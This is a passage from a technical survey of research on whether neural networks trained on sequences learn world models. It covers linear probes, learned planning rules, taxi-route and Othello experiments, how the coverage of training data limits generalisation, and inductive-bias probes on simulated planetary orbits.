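A model that updated the whole world state as it read should represent all seven boxes by the time it reached the question. The researchers trained linear probes on the last word before the answer. Probes that predicted which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, against 12% for guessing. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers also found no sign of the updated contents in the sentences that described the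 operations.

The model appears to gather the relevant facts in parallel once the question specifies a box. If it had worked through the changes to that box in order, with each layer handling a further operation, probes should have found the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but they did not. This parallel process resembles the lookup possible in the three-block example, and Tang and colleagues suggest that it works because the operations name the objects.

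The shortcut is flawed in how it handles removal. When an object is removed in the text, the model marks the word for that object as removed, which later makes the object less likely to appear in the answer. When Tang and colleagues erased this mark from the activations, the model listed the object again. Erasing the corresponding information from the box number did not have this effect. The mark is therefore attached to the object in general, not to the object in a particular box.

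In the original test, each object exists in only one place, so removing it everywhere gives the same answer as removing it from the right box. Tang and colleagues predicted from the mechanism that the model would fail where these differ, and wrote 300 examples of each of three such situations. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
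|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The instruction about the hat is impossible to follow, since the hat is not in the box it is supposed to be removed from. The examples with the pill and the peach follow the rules, and a program that tracked the contents of each box would get them right. The larger model almost always got the peach example right, so it must take some account of the order of operations.

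Erasing the mark restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures with the hat and the pill. For the peach, it worked in only 24% of the smaller model's failures, probably because the model also has to put the operations in the right order. So the mark is a major cause of the errors, and it would have been hard to detect from scores on the original test.

### Learning the rules of actions

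Networks trained from scratch on one small world can do better. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, tested whether a transformer could learn the rules of a world well enough for a separate planning program to use them. STRIPS is a standard way of writing such rules. It describes a state *s* as the set of facts that are true, and gives each action *a* a list of facts it requires, a list it makes true and a list it makes false. If the required facts are all in *s*, the next state is

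$$s' = (s \cup \text{add}(a)) \setminus \text{del}(a)$$

For example, a gripper can stack block A on block B only if it is holding A and B is clear. Afterwards, A is on B, A is clear, B is no longer clear, and the gripper is empty.

To check whether an action is possible, a network can find the most recent action that changed each required fact. Ordinary attention spreads its weight over many positions, so picking out the most recent one becomes harder as the record grows. The researchers therefore used *stick-breaking attention*, which computes the weight that position *i* gives to an earlier position *j* as

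$$S'(i,j) = S(i,j)\prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1}\big(1 - S(i,k)\big)$$

Here *S*(*i*, *j*) is a score between 0 and 1 for how relevant position *j* is. If the latest action scores 0.9 and the one before it scores 0.8, the latest gets a weight of 0.9 and the other gets 0.8 of the remaining 0.1, which is 0.08. When every score is 0 or 1, all the weight goes to the most recent relevant action.

The training data consisted of 100,000 records of random actions, each labeled as possible or impossible. This is more information than ordinary next-token training provides, because a normal record contains only actions that happened. Balogh and Jelasity's point that valid examples alone cannot guarantee the right rules therefore does not apply here. The records also gave the starting facts, and special test actions at the end revealed which facts were then true, but the records did not describe the states in between.

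The researchers compared stick-breaking attention with two standard transformers, which mark positions either with rotary encodings or with sinusoidal ones. All three classified at least 99.4% of the training records without a single error. The test records were up to four times as long, or twice as long for the maze:

| World | Stick-breaking | Rotary | Sinusoidal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight blocks | 99.8% | 36.3% | 23.7% |
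| Ferry carrying cars | 99.9% | 53.0% | 25.8% |
| Sliding tiles | 99.7% | 40.2% | 25.3% |
| Maze | 95.8% | 57.8% | 51.0% |
| Package delivery | 98.7% | 41.2% | 28.1% |

The lengths of the test records were spread evenly up to the maximum, so about a quarter of the test records, or half for the maze, were no longer than the training records. The sinusoidal network's scores are close to these shares, which suggests that it failed on almost every longer record.

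To extract the rules, the researchers added a test action after each step of a record and had the network predict whether it was possible. A test for "B is clear", for instance, is possible only if B is clear, so the predictions imply a particular state. The researchers then compared the states before and after each action. They counted a fact as required for an action if it was true at least 95% of the time before that action, and used the most common change as the action's effect.

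A standard planning program used these rules to find plans for new starting arrangements and goals. With rules extracted from the short training records, its plans succeeded on all the test problems in four worlds and on 98% in the maze, whichever network the rules came from. With rules extracted from the long records, the plans succeeded at least 93% of the time for the network with stick-breaking attention, but at most 32% for the other two networks.

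Ordinary transformers had therefore learned enough about each action to support perfect planning, but they could not keep applying that knowledge in long records. The extracted rules were more reliable than the networks partly because taking the most common answer removes occasional errors. The method also supplied the names of the facts through the test actions, so it does not show that the networks would have organised the world into those facts on their own.

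The researchers also built a transformer structured like STRIPS, with one attention head for each fact. It can represent every rule exactly, but it was harder to train. With eight blocks and the same kind of records, it correctly classified 54.4% of the training records on average and 97.9% in its best run, compared with an average of 100% for stick-breaking attention.

Language models fine-tuned on block-stacking plans show a similar gap between what they represent and what they output. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that linear probes could recover whether an action was valid, along with some facts about the state. In some cases, the activations separated valid from invalid actions when the output probabilities did not. Training on random moves, which covered more arrangements, produced a more complete world model.

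### Programs for a robot on a grid

In the box task and the STRIPS worlds, a network can often find a fact by looking up the last action that changed it. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied a world where this lookup does not work. A robot moves on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles, following commands to move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. The command "move" does not name a location, and its effect depends on the robot's position and direction and whether an obstacle is in the way, and therefore on the earlier commands.

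Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the grids the program produced from them, but never the grids in between. When given new pairs of grids, the trained network wrote a program that worked for all five pairs in 92.4% of cases.

They then tested whether the network's activations contained the robot's state after each command it wrote. The probes predicted the robot's position relative to its start, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. Averaged over the three, a linear probe was 63.2% accurate, and a neural probe with two hidden layers was 82.3% accurate. In the second half of training, probe accuracy rose along with the network's ability to write working programs.

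As with game records, a powerful probe might compute the state itself from a stored list of commands. Jin and Rinard tested for this by changing what the commands mean. In one version of their test, left and right turns swap meanings. In another, all five commands change meaning, so that "turn right", for example, moves the robot forward. Jin and Rinard computed where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict this from the network's original activations. Hewitt and Liang's random labels would not be a fair control here, because no probe could compute them by following a program, but a probe that only carried out a stored list of commands should learn the new meanings about as well as the old ones.

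| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes always recovered the original meanings more accurately than the altered ones, so they were not just carrying out a list of commands. The 82.3% would be misleading without this control, because the same kind of probe reached 76.1% for a robot that followed rules the network had never learned. The drop was smaller when only left and right changed places, as expected, because the robot's new path is then often a mirror image of the old one.

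One other explanation remains possible, because the text before each program shows the grid where the robot should end up under the original meanings but not under the changed ones. A probe could use that information to guess the original path more accurately, even if the network did not follow the robot from command to command.

Jin and Rinard also found some evidence that the network represents where the robot will go next. A probe with two hidden layers predicted the state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that assumed the current state would not change. For one command ahead, the probe was less accurate than the baseline (79.2% compared with 83.9%), but the baseline had the advantage of using the true current state. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands but did not edit the network's activations, so it is still unknown whether the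 network uses its representation of the robot's state to choose the next command.

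## How the coverage of the training data limits the model

Predictions in contexts that never occur don't affect the loss, so two predictors can both reach the minimum loss and still predict completely different continuations of such a context.

In chess, for example, a pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes a queen, rook, bishop or knight, whichever the player chooses. Players nearly always choose a queen, so suppose they always do in one collection of games. In the notation Balogh and Jelasity used for their networks, "a7a8q" means that a pawn moves from a7 to a8 and becomes a queen. The move "a7a8n", where it becomes a knight, never appears in this collection.

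If pawns in the training games always promote to queens, an optimal predictor must give the queen a probability of 1 after the pawn move "a7a8", as if the other three choices were illegal. Any prediction after "a7a8n" is optimal, because the games never contain a promotion to a knight. One predictor could predict knight moves for the new piece and another could predict queen moves, and their losses would be identical. Adding more games of the same kind would not change this.

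If trained networks do agree about cases outside their data, the agreement must come from the network's design and the training method, which favour some solutions over others. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain that many settings of the weights can have the same low loss but solve the problem in different ways, and so generalise differently. To describe which settings are favoured, they use singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each region of possible weights given the data. After *n* examples, the odds of a solution *u* against a solution *v* are approximately

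$$\log\frac{p(u)}{p(v)} \approx n\,\big[L(v) - L(u)\big] + \big[\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)\big]\log n$$

Here *L* is the average loss, and *λ* measures how complex the solution is. If the losses are equal, the simpler solution is more probable. With few enough examples, a simpler solution can be more probable even if its loss is slightly higher. For instance, if its loss is higher by 0.001 but its complexity is lower by 10, it is more probable under the formula until there are about 117,000 examples.

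A rule that lets a promoted knight move like any other knight is probably simpler than one that makes an exception for it, so a network might handle the missing case correctly. But a rule that seems simple to a person may not be simple for a network. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also caution that ordinary training does not necessarily find the weights that Bayesian inference favours.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

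Vafa and colleagues tested the effect of coverage with a street map of Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. Each training sequence gave a starting intersection, a destination, a list of directions such as "east" or "northwest", and an end-of-trip marker. The world state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million possible states.

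The starting points and destinations came from New York taxi records. The records did not include routes, so the researchers constructed them in three ways. The first data set used the shortest path for each trip. The second used the shortest path after the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic. The third used random walks through the city. For each data set, they trained one transformer with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and kept the one that predicted new routes better. This was the smaller transformer for the first data set and the larger one for the other two.

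By ordinary measures, all three networks did very well. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they generated for new trips were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time, although no test trip had the same start and destination as a training trip. The table also gives the scores for compression, which checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same state, and distinction, which checks whether it separates different states:

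| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next turns | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 31 million | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

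The low recall for the first two networks follows partly from their data, since a legal turn that never lies on a shortest path should get a probability near zero, like the knight in the chess example. The low compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the shortest path from an intersection to a destination does not depend on how the driver got there. However, the researchers built the route beginnings for this test from random walks, so many of them were probably unlike anything in the shortest-path data.

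The network trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly. But for half of the states, it accepted different continuations after two routes to the same place.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They had each network generate routes for 6,400 trips and followed each route through the real intersections. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, their program added a false street at that point, choosing the one that made the most of the remaining route valid. It could add only streets below a maximum length, and only a limited number at each intersection.

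The map for the random-walk network contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to cross others on flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers took correct routes and added random errors to the same proportion of them as the network got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. Such a map depends on the rules of the program that draws it and doesn't show anything inside the network, but the maps remained incoherent when the researchers varied those rules.

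The trips in this exercise also tested coverage, because their starting points and destinations were spread evenly over the city. The training trips had followed the pattern of real taxi rides. On the evenly spread trips, the share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%.

### What a detour does

A driver in the shortest-path data never leaves the shortest path, so the context after a wrong turn has a probability of zero or close to it. Vafa and colleagues created such contexts by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. They made sure that a route to the destination still existed after every detour. The table shows the share of routes that were valid:

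| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest-path routes average about 38 turns, so at a detour rate of 1%, around 68% of them would have no detour. That is close to the 69% that were valid, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid. Results were similar when each detour took the legal turn with the lowest predicted probability instead of a random one. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 93% of the time when half of the turns were detours of this kind.

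An accurate world state would have protected the shortest-path network from errors after detours. If the network had reduced each history to the current intersection and the destination, its state after a detour would have been the same as at the start of a new trip from that intersection, and the training data contain many such trips. Recognising that two histories lead to the same state therefore extends the coverage of the data, because what a network learns from one history also applies to the other.

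This may also explain a result from Li and colleagues. They trained an Othello network without the games that began with one of the four opening moves, and it still predicted legal moves in those games. Many of the positions were probably similar to ones in its training data.

### Tournament games and random games

The tournament version of Othello-GPT, whose most probable move was illegal in 5.17% of positions, had trained on about 112,000 games. The random version, with a rate of 0.01%, had trained on 20 million. Vafa and colleagues applied their own measures to both:

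| Training games | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Legal games, detours at 1% of moves | Legal games, detours at 10% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

Both networks produced only legal games when they chose every move themselves. The tournament network failed to keep playing legally when a detour replaced its choice with a random legal move.

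Researchers disagree about why. Balogh and Jelasity, following earlier work, argue that a network trained on good players' games cannot distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, since neither appears in those games. This could explain the low recall, because the network should give bad moves little probability. It does not directly explain the 5.17%, which counts only the network's first choice. A network that treated bad moves as illegal could still choose a legal one.

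The number of games is a simpler explanation for the illegal moves. Yuan and Søgaard trained their seven language models on different amounts of each kind of data and tested them on new games of the same kind. With 20,000 games, the models without pretraining chose illegal moves in 5–18% of positions for tournament games and 24–38% for random games. The rate fell to 4–6% with the full tournament set of roughly 120,000 games, and to 14–21% with 200,000 random games. For a similar number of games, the tournament models chose legal moves more often, probably because good play is more predictable. Only the much larger set of random games brought the rate below 0.1%.

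These figures do not measure how the models would respond to detours, because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on familiar kinds of games. Vafa and colleagues did not compare Othello networks trained on equal numbers of games, so the effect of variety in the training games remains uncertain.

The taxi data give some evidence that more training data is not enough by itself. The shortest paths with traffic contained 1.7 billion tokens, 14 times as many as the ordinary shortest paths, and the network trained on them was much larger, yet it did no better on compression and detours. Another network of this larger size did far better when trained on random walks, which contained 4.7 billion tokens, less than three times as many as the paths with traffic. The most likely reason is that random walks include turns that efficient routes leave out.

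In chess, however, networks trained on random games made illegal moves more often than networks trained on high-quality games. Balogh and Jelasity trained one network on 500,000 games of each kind and had both play against an opponent that chose random legal moves. The network trained on random games made an illegal move in 95% of its games, compared with 82% for the other. With larger data sets, the rates were 67% after training on ten million random games and 11% after training on 16 million human games.

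All of these games started from openings in the network's own training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started the games with random moves instead, the network trained on human games became less reliable the further the opening took it from ordinary play:

| Random moves in the opening | Illegal move against a random opponent | Illegal move against an opponent trying to cause one |
|---|---|---|
| None (opening from training data) | 11% | 39% |
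| 20 | 24% | 67% |
| 40 | 36% | 79% |
| 60 | 50% | 86% |

They suspect this network seemed sound because it gives a high probability to only a few good moves, which steers games back towards familiar positions. But even after 60 random moves, it made illegal moves in fewer games than the network trained on ten million random games. The comparison is not exact, because the data sets differ in size and the games can differ in length, but it does not support the idea that random data are always better.

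Balogh and Jelasity also tried to remove the confusion between bad and illegal moves by training networks on the same games with the full set of legal moves as the target at each step. Many of these networks still failed once games passed 150 moves, so these targets did not make up for the late positions in long games that were missing from the training data.

### How many tasks a network needs

The taxi and Othello data sets differ in several ways at once. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment that could vary the variety of the data without changing its amount. In each training sequence, a hidden rule turned each list of eight numbers into a single number by multiplying each by a fixed weight, summing the products and adding some noise. A transformer saw up to 16 lists,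 each followed by its result, and had to predict each result before seeing it.

Each set of eight weights is a *task*. The researchers fixed the number of tasks in the training data and drew every training sequence from one of those tasks. They then tested the network on new tasks.

For a fixed list of training tasks, we can write down the optimal predictor. It estimates the weights as an average over the known tasks *w*₁, ..., *w_M*, in which a task counts for more if it fits the examples seen so far:

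$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w_i \cdot x_j\big)^2\right)$$

Here *x* is a list of numbers, *y* is its result and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. If any weights could occur, not only the listed ones, the optimal method would be ridge regression, a standard technique that estimates the weights directly from the examples.

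An example with one weight shows how much the optimal predictor for the training data can differ from ridge regression. Suppose the training data contain only the weights 1 and 3, and a new sequence uses the weight 5, with examples that map 1 to 5 and 2 to 10. Neither training weight fits these examples, but 3 fits so much better than 1 that the optimal predictor gives it practically all the probability and predicts 9 for an input of 3. With the noise variance of 0.25 used in the experiment, ridge regression estimates the weight as 4.76 and predicts 14.3, much closer to the correct 15.

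With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the optimal predictor for its training data. It did very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks generally made the transformer more specialised in them. Above the threshold, more sequences brought it closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as that method does.

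Ridge regression has a higher loss on the training tasks than the optimal predictor for them, but that predictor would have done worse on new tasks. The network could therefore solve new tasks only because it was not optimal on its training data. This is an exception to the idea that better prediction brings a network closer to the process behind the data, though it fits the theory that training may prefer a simpler solution with a slightly higher loss.

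The threshold for smaller networks stayed the same when the researchers trained them four times as long, which suggests that the result is not due to too little training. A blurred memory of the training tasks does not explain the result either, because the transformer also beat a version of the optimal predictor in which the researchers had blurred the tasks by the best possible amount.

Making a small network larger raised the threshold, and penalizing large weights more strongly lowered it, with some loss of accuracy. The threshold also rose with the length of the lists, to roughly 32,768 tasks for lists of 16 numbers and 65,536 for lists of 32. This increase is modest, given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length.

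Later studies support the general result. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, proved that a simplified one-layer model can be trained effectively on a small number of tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* uses a different measure of task diversity and also finds a shift from a solution that works only on the kinds of tasks in training to one that works more widely.

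However, the new tasks in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues were fairly similar to the training tasks. Every task was linear, and the researchers drew the new weights from the same normal distribution as the old ones. The network had to generalize to weights between and around those it was trained on, but not to a different kind of rule.

### Moving balls and new combinations of objects

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested video generators separately on cases inside and outside the range of their training data. They trained the generators on simulated balls that followed known laws of mechanics. The generators were diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually turn it into a video. Each one received the first three frames of a video, enough to work out a ball's velocity, and had to produce the rest.

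The simplest videos showed a ball moving at constant speed. A model with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012 on new videos with ball sizes and speeds within the training range. The method for measuring velocity accounted for 0.010 of that error. Outside the range, the model's error was 0.427. More data made little difference to the error there, which for a model with 90 million parameters was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

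The researchers then left gaps in the training speeds while keeping the number of videos at 200,000. In one data set, every ball moved at a speed between 1.0 and 1.25 or between 3.75 and 4.0. When the first frames showed a ball at a medium speed, the generated ball tended to slow down or speed up to match the training data, which breaks the law of inertia. With a narrower gap, the model usually kept the right speed. Adding back part of the missing range also helped, and because the total number of videos stayed the same, this improvement clearly came from variety.

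Gaps in the training data did much less harm when training examples surrounded them. For collisions between two balls, the researchers left out certain combinations of starting speeds. The model made small errors on omitted combinations in the middle of the training region and large errors on those beyond its edge.

In another test, the training balls all moved fast and from left to right. Given a slow ball, the model made it speed up. When the researchers added mirror images of the training videos, the model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. They conclude that the model copied the most similar training example instead of learning the law.

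An experiment with colours and shapes shows how two rules can fit the same data. All the balls in the training videos were red and all the squares were blue, so "objects keep their shape" and "red objects are balls" were both true of every video. In all 1,400 tests, the model turned a red square shown in the first frames into a ball, or a blue ball into a square. Similar comparisons showed that the models gave priority to colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. The data could not have determined this order, so it must reflect a bias in the models or their training.

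New combinations of familiar objects gave better results. The researchers used a simulator in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. They trained on 6, 30 or 60 of these combinations and kept ten others for testing. People then judged whether each generated video was physically plausible:

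| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations in the smallest set included every pair of object types, yet two thirds of the model's videos of new combinations were implausible. The larger sets also contained more videos, but all the models trained for the same number of steps. A smaller model trained on 60 combinations produced implausible videos in 24% of new cases, so network size also mattered.

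*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that whether a video is physically plausible can be read from the internal states of video diffusion models, even when the models generate videos that break physical laws. A model can therefore fail outside its training data even though its internal states contain some of the relevant information, which it may or may not use.

*Apple-$\pi$* (2026) tests video models on scenes that involve one physical law and scenes that combine several. The models generally did worse on the combined scenes, where the position and speed that result from one law become the starting point for the next. They also did worse on real videos than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same.

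### Behaviour that hides the effects of actions

In many data sets, outcomes depend on people's actions, and people do not act at random. Suppose that a vehicle's next speed is 0.9 times its current speed plus 0.5 times the driver's action. If the driver always chooses an action of −0.4 times the current speed, the next speed in the data is always 0.7 times the current one. A model that ignores the action and multiplies the speed by 0.7 is as accurate on this data as the true rule. At a speed of 10, both predict 7. If the driver's action is 0 instead, the true next speed is 9, but the model still predicts 7.

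Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, worked out how varied the behaviour has to be for a model to recover the true rule. They consider a hidden state *z* and an action *a* that follow

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \text{noise}$$

The learner receives an observation, such as an image, that contains all the information about the state *z* in scrambled form. Like the control systems that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested, the learner has an encoder and a dynamics function. Its internal vectors must follow a standard normal distribution, so the encoder cannot give every observation the same vector.

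The theorem requires two quantities to be positive, and both depend on the behaviour that produced the data:

$$\rho = \lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(a_t \mid z_t)]\big), \qquad \gamma = \lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2, \quad R = \text{Cov}(Az_t + Ba_t)$$

Here *λ*min and *λ*max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of a matrix. The first quantity, *ρ*, measures how much the actions still vary once the state is known, in the direction where they vary least. *ρ* is zero for the driver who always reacts the same way to a given speed.

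The second quantity, *γ*, concerns the hidden state. The eigenvalues of *R* give the predictable share of the variation in each direction of the next state. More complicated features, such as the square of a state variable, can also be predictable, but the predictable share of their variation is at most the square of the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.7, both variables are more predictable than any such feature, since 0.8² is 0.64. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, the condition fails, and a learner might represent a complicated feature of the first variable instead of the second variable.

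Zhang and colleagues proved that if both quantities are positive, any learner that reaches the minimum loss recovers the hidden state, apart from a rotation or reflection. It also recovers the average effect of every action in every state, including combinations very rare in the data. This conclusion is stronger than the chess example supports, because the theorem assumes that the world is linear and that its states and actions are normally distributed. Under those assumptions, every combination has a nonzero probability, and the common cases determine the rare ones.

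A learner that is only nearly optimal has much weaker guarantees. For any small excess loss *δ* on the training behaviour, Zhang and colleagues construct a model whose error is *δ*/*ρ* when the actions vary freely. If a driver follows a fixed policy with added random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.1, *ρ* is 0.01 and the error can be 100 times as large for freely chosen actions as for the driver's own. The shortest-path taxi data resemble data from a driver with no random variation, because the turn at a given intersection is nearly always the same for a given destination.

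Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on four kinds of scrambled observations. When the actions had no random variation, the networks accurately predicted the results of the usual actions but made large errors for other actions. These errors shrank as the variation increased, although the networks recovered the hidden state well at every level of variation. In a separate test, the accuracy of the recovered state changed smoothly as *γ* passed through zero, so a positive *γ* is enough for recovery but may not be necessary.

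The errors also affected planning. A planner used each network to choose the sequence of actions predicted to bring the state closest to a goal. When the training actions varied little, the chosen sequence could end far from the predicted state. The planner came close to nearly every goal it could reach when the training actions varied enough.

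## Whether the learned model carries over to new tasks

A world model should also help a network with tasks it was not trained on. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from its elliptical orbit, but he could not use that method to predict the path of a cannonball. Isaac Newton's laws apply to both. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks that predict sequences well have learned similarly general rules. They gave trained networks new tasks that depend on the world state and examined how they extrapolated from a few examples.

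### The inductive bias probe

A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to give some answers rather than others for new inputs when the data set doesn't determine the answers. If a network has learned the states of its world, it should tend to give answers that depend only on the state.

To measure this, the researchers take a small set of sequences and give each one a label that depends only on the state it leads to. They fine-tune the network on these labels (continue its training on the new task) and record its predictions for other sequences. They do this 100 times, each time starting from the original network with new random labels. Often no single answer is correct for a new sequence, because the data set may not include its state, so the researchers compare the network's predictions with each other.

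Let *φ*(*x*) be the world state after a sequence *x*, and let *m_D*(*x*) be the prediction, 0 or 1, of the network fine-tuned on data set *D*. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) = \varphi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) \neq \varphi(x')\big)$$

where the probabilities run over pairs of sequences and over data sets. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, by treating sequences that lead to the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states.

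One of the test worlds is a line of positions, which MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares to a row of lily pads. A frog starts on the first pad and calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. If there are four pads, "right" and "right, right, left" both put the frog on pad 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" put it on pad 3. In each data set, every pad has a random label.

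A learner that goes by the pad always gives the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same pad, so its R-IB is 1. The two pads get the same label half the time by chance, so its D-IB is 1/2, which is what a perfect learner should score. A learner that goes by the legal moves cannot separate pads 2 and 3, because the frog can move either way from both. Its R-IB is also 1, but its D-IB is 0. A third learner might guess separately for every sequence. The researchers rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which gives:

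| Learner | R-IB | D-IB | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the pad | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Goes by the legal moves | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses for each sequence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

A high D-IB is therefore worth little without a high R-IB, since random guessing also produces it.

### Planetary orbits

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the planets' coordinates at intervals of a week or six months, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next positions. On new systems, its *R²* was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps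 ahead.

The states here are continuous, so the researchers used a more general version of the probe. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They compared its predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

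They also fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on a planet. In a first test on our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data, its force predictions were poor. In a second test they used 9,000 simulated systems for fine-tuning and predicted the strength of the force in 1,000 others. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and *r* is the distance between them. The search found these formulas instead:

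| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it used the oracle's predictions. The oracle only averaged the forces at the two most similar states in its training data, so the task was easy for a learner that used the state.

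Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from one fine-tuned network's predictions on one set of test systems, so the network's behavior could not have differed between samples. A simpler reading is that no short formula fits the predictions, so the search returns a different, poorly fitting one each time.

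The oracle also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit around a star, so a network can infer the planet's acceleration from its positions but hardly anything about its mass. Even an optimal predictor would not need the mass, and the network cannot calculate the force without it. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where each body noticeably moves the other. That network did no better, and its formula was *m*₁/*e*^*r*. The missing mass therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the failure.

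### Lily pads and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues applied the two measures to lines of two to five positions and to Othello. They compared a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a transformer, and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that, like the RNN and LSTM, carries a running memory from token to token. After next-token training, each network's most probable move was always legal on the line of five positions and legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

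The table compares networks fine-tuned from random weights with networks fine-tuned after next-token training. The first number in each cell is for random weights:

| Network | Five positions: R-IB | Five positions: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.24 → 0.56 | 0.99 → 0.85 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.51 → 0.65 | 0.67 → 0.45 |
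| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.84 → 0.59 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.34 → 0.60 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
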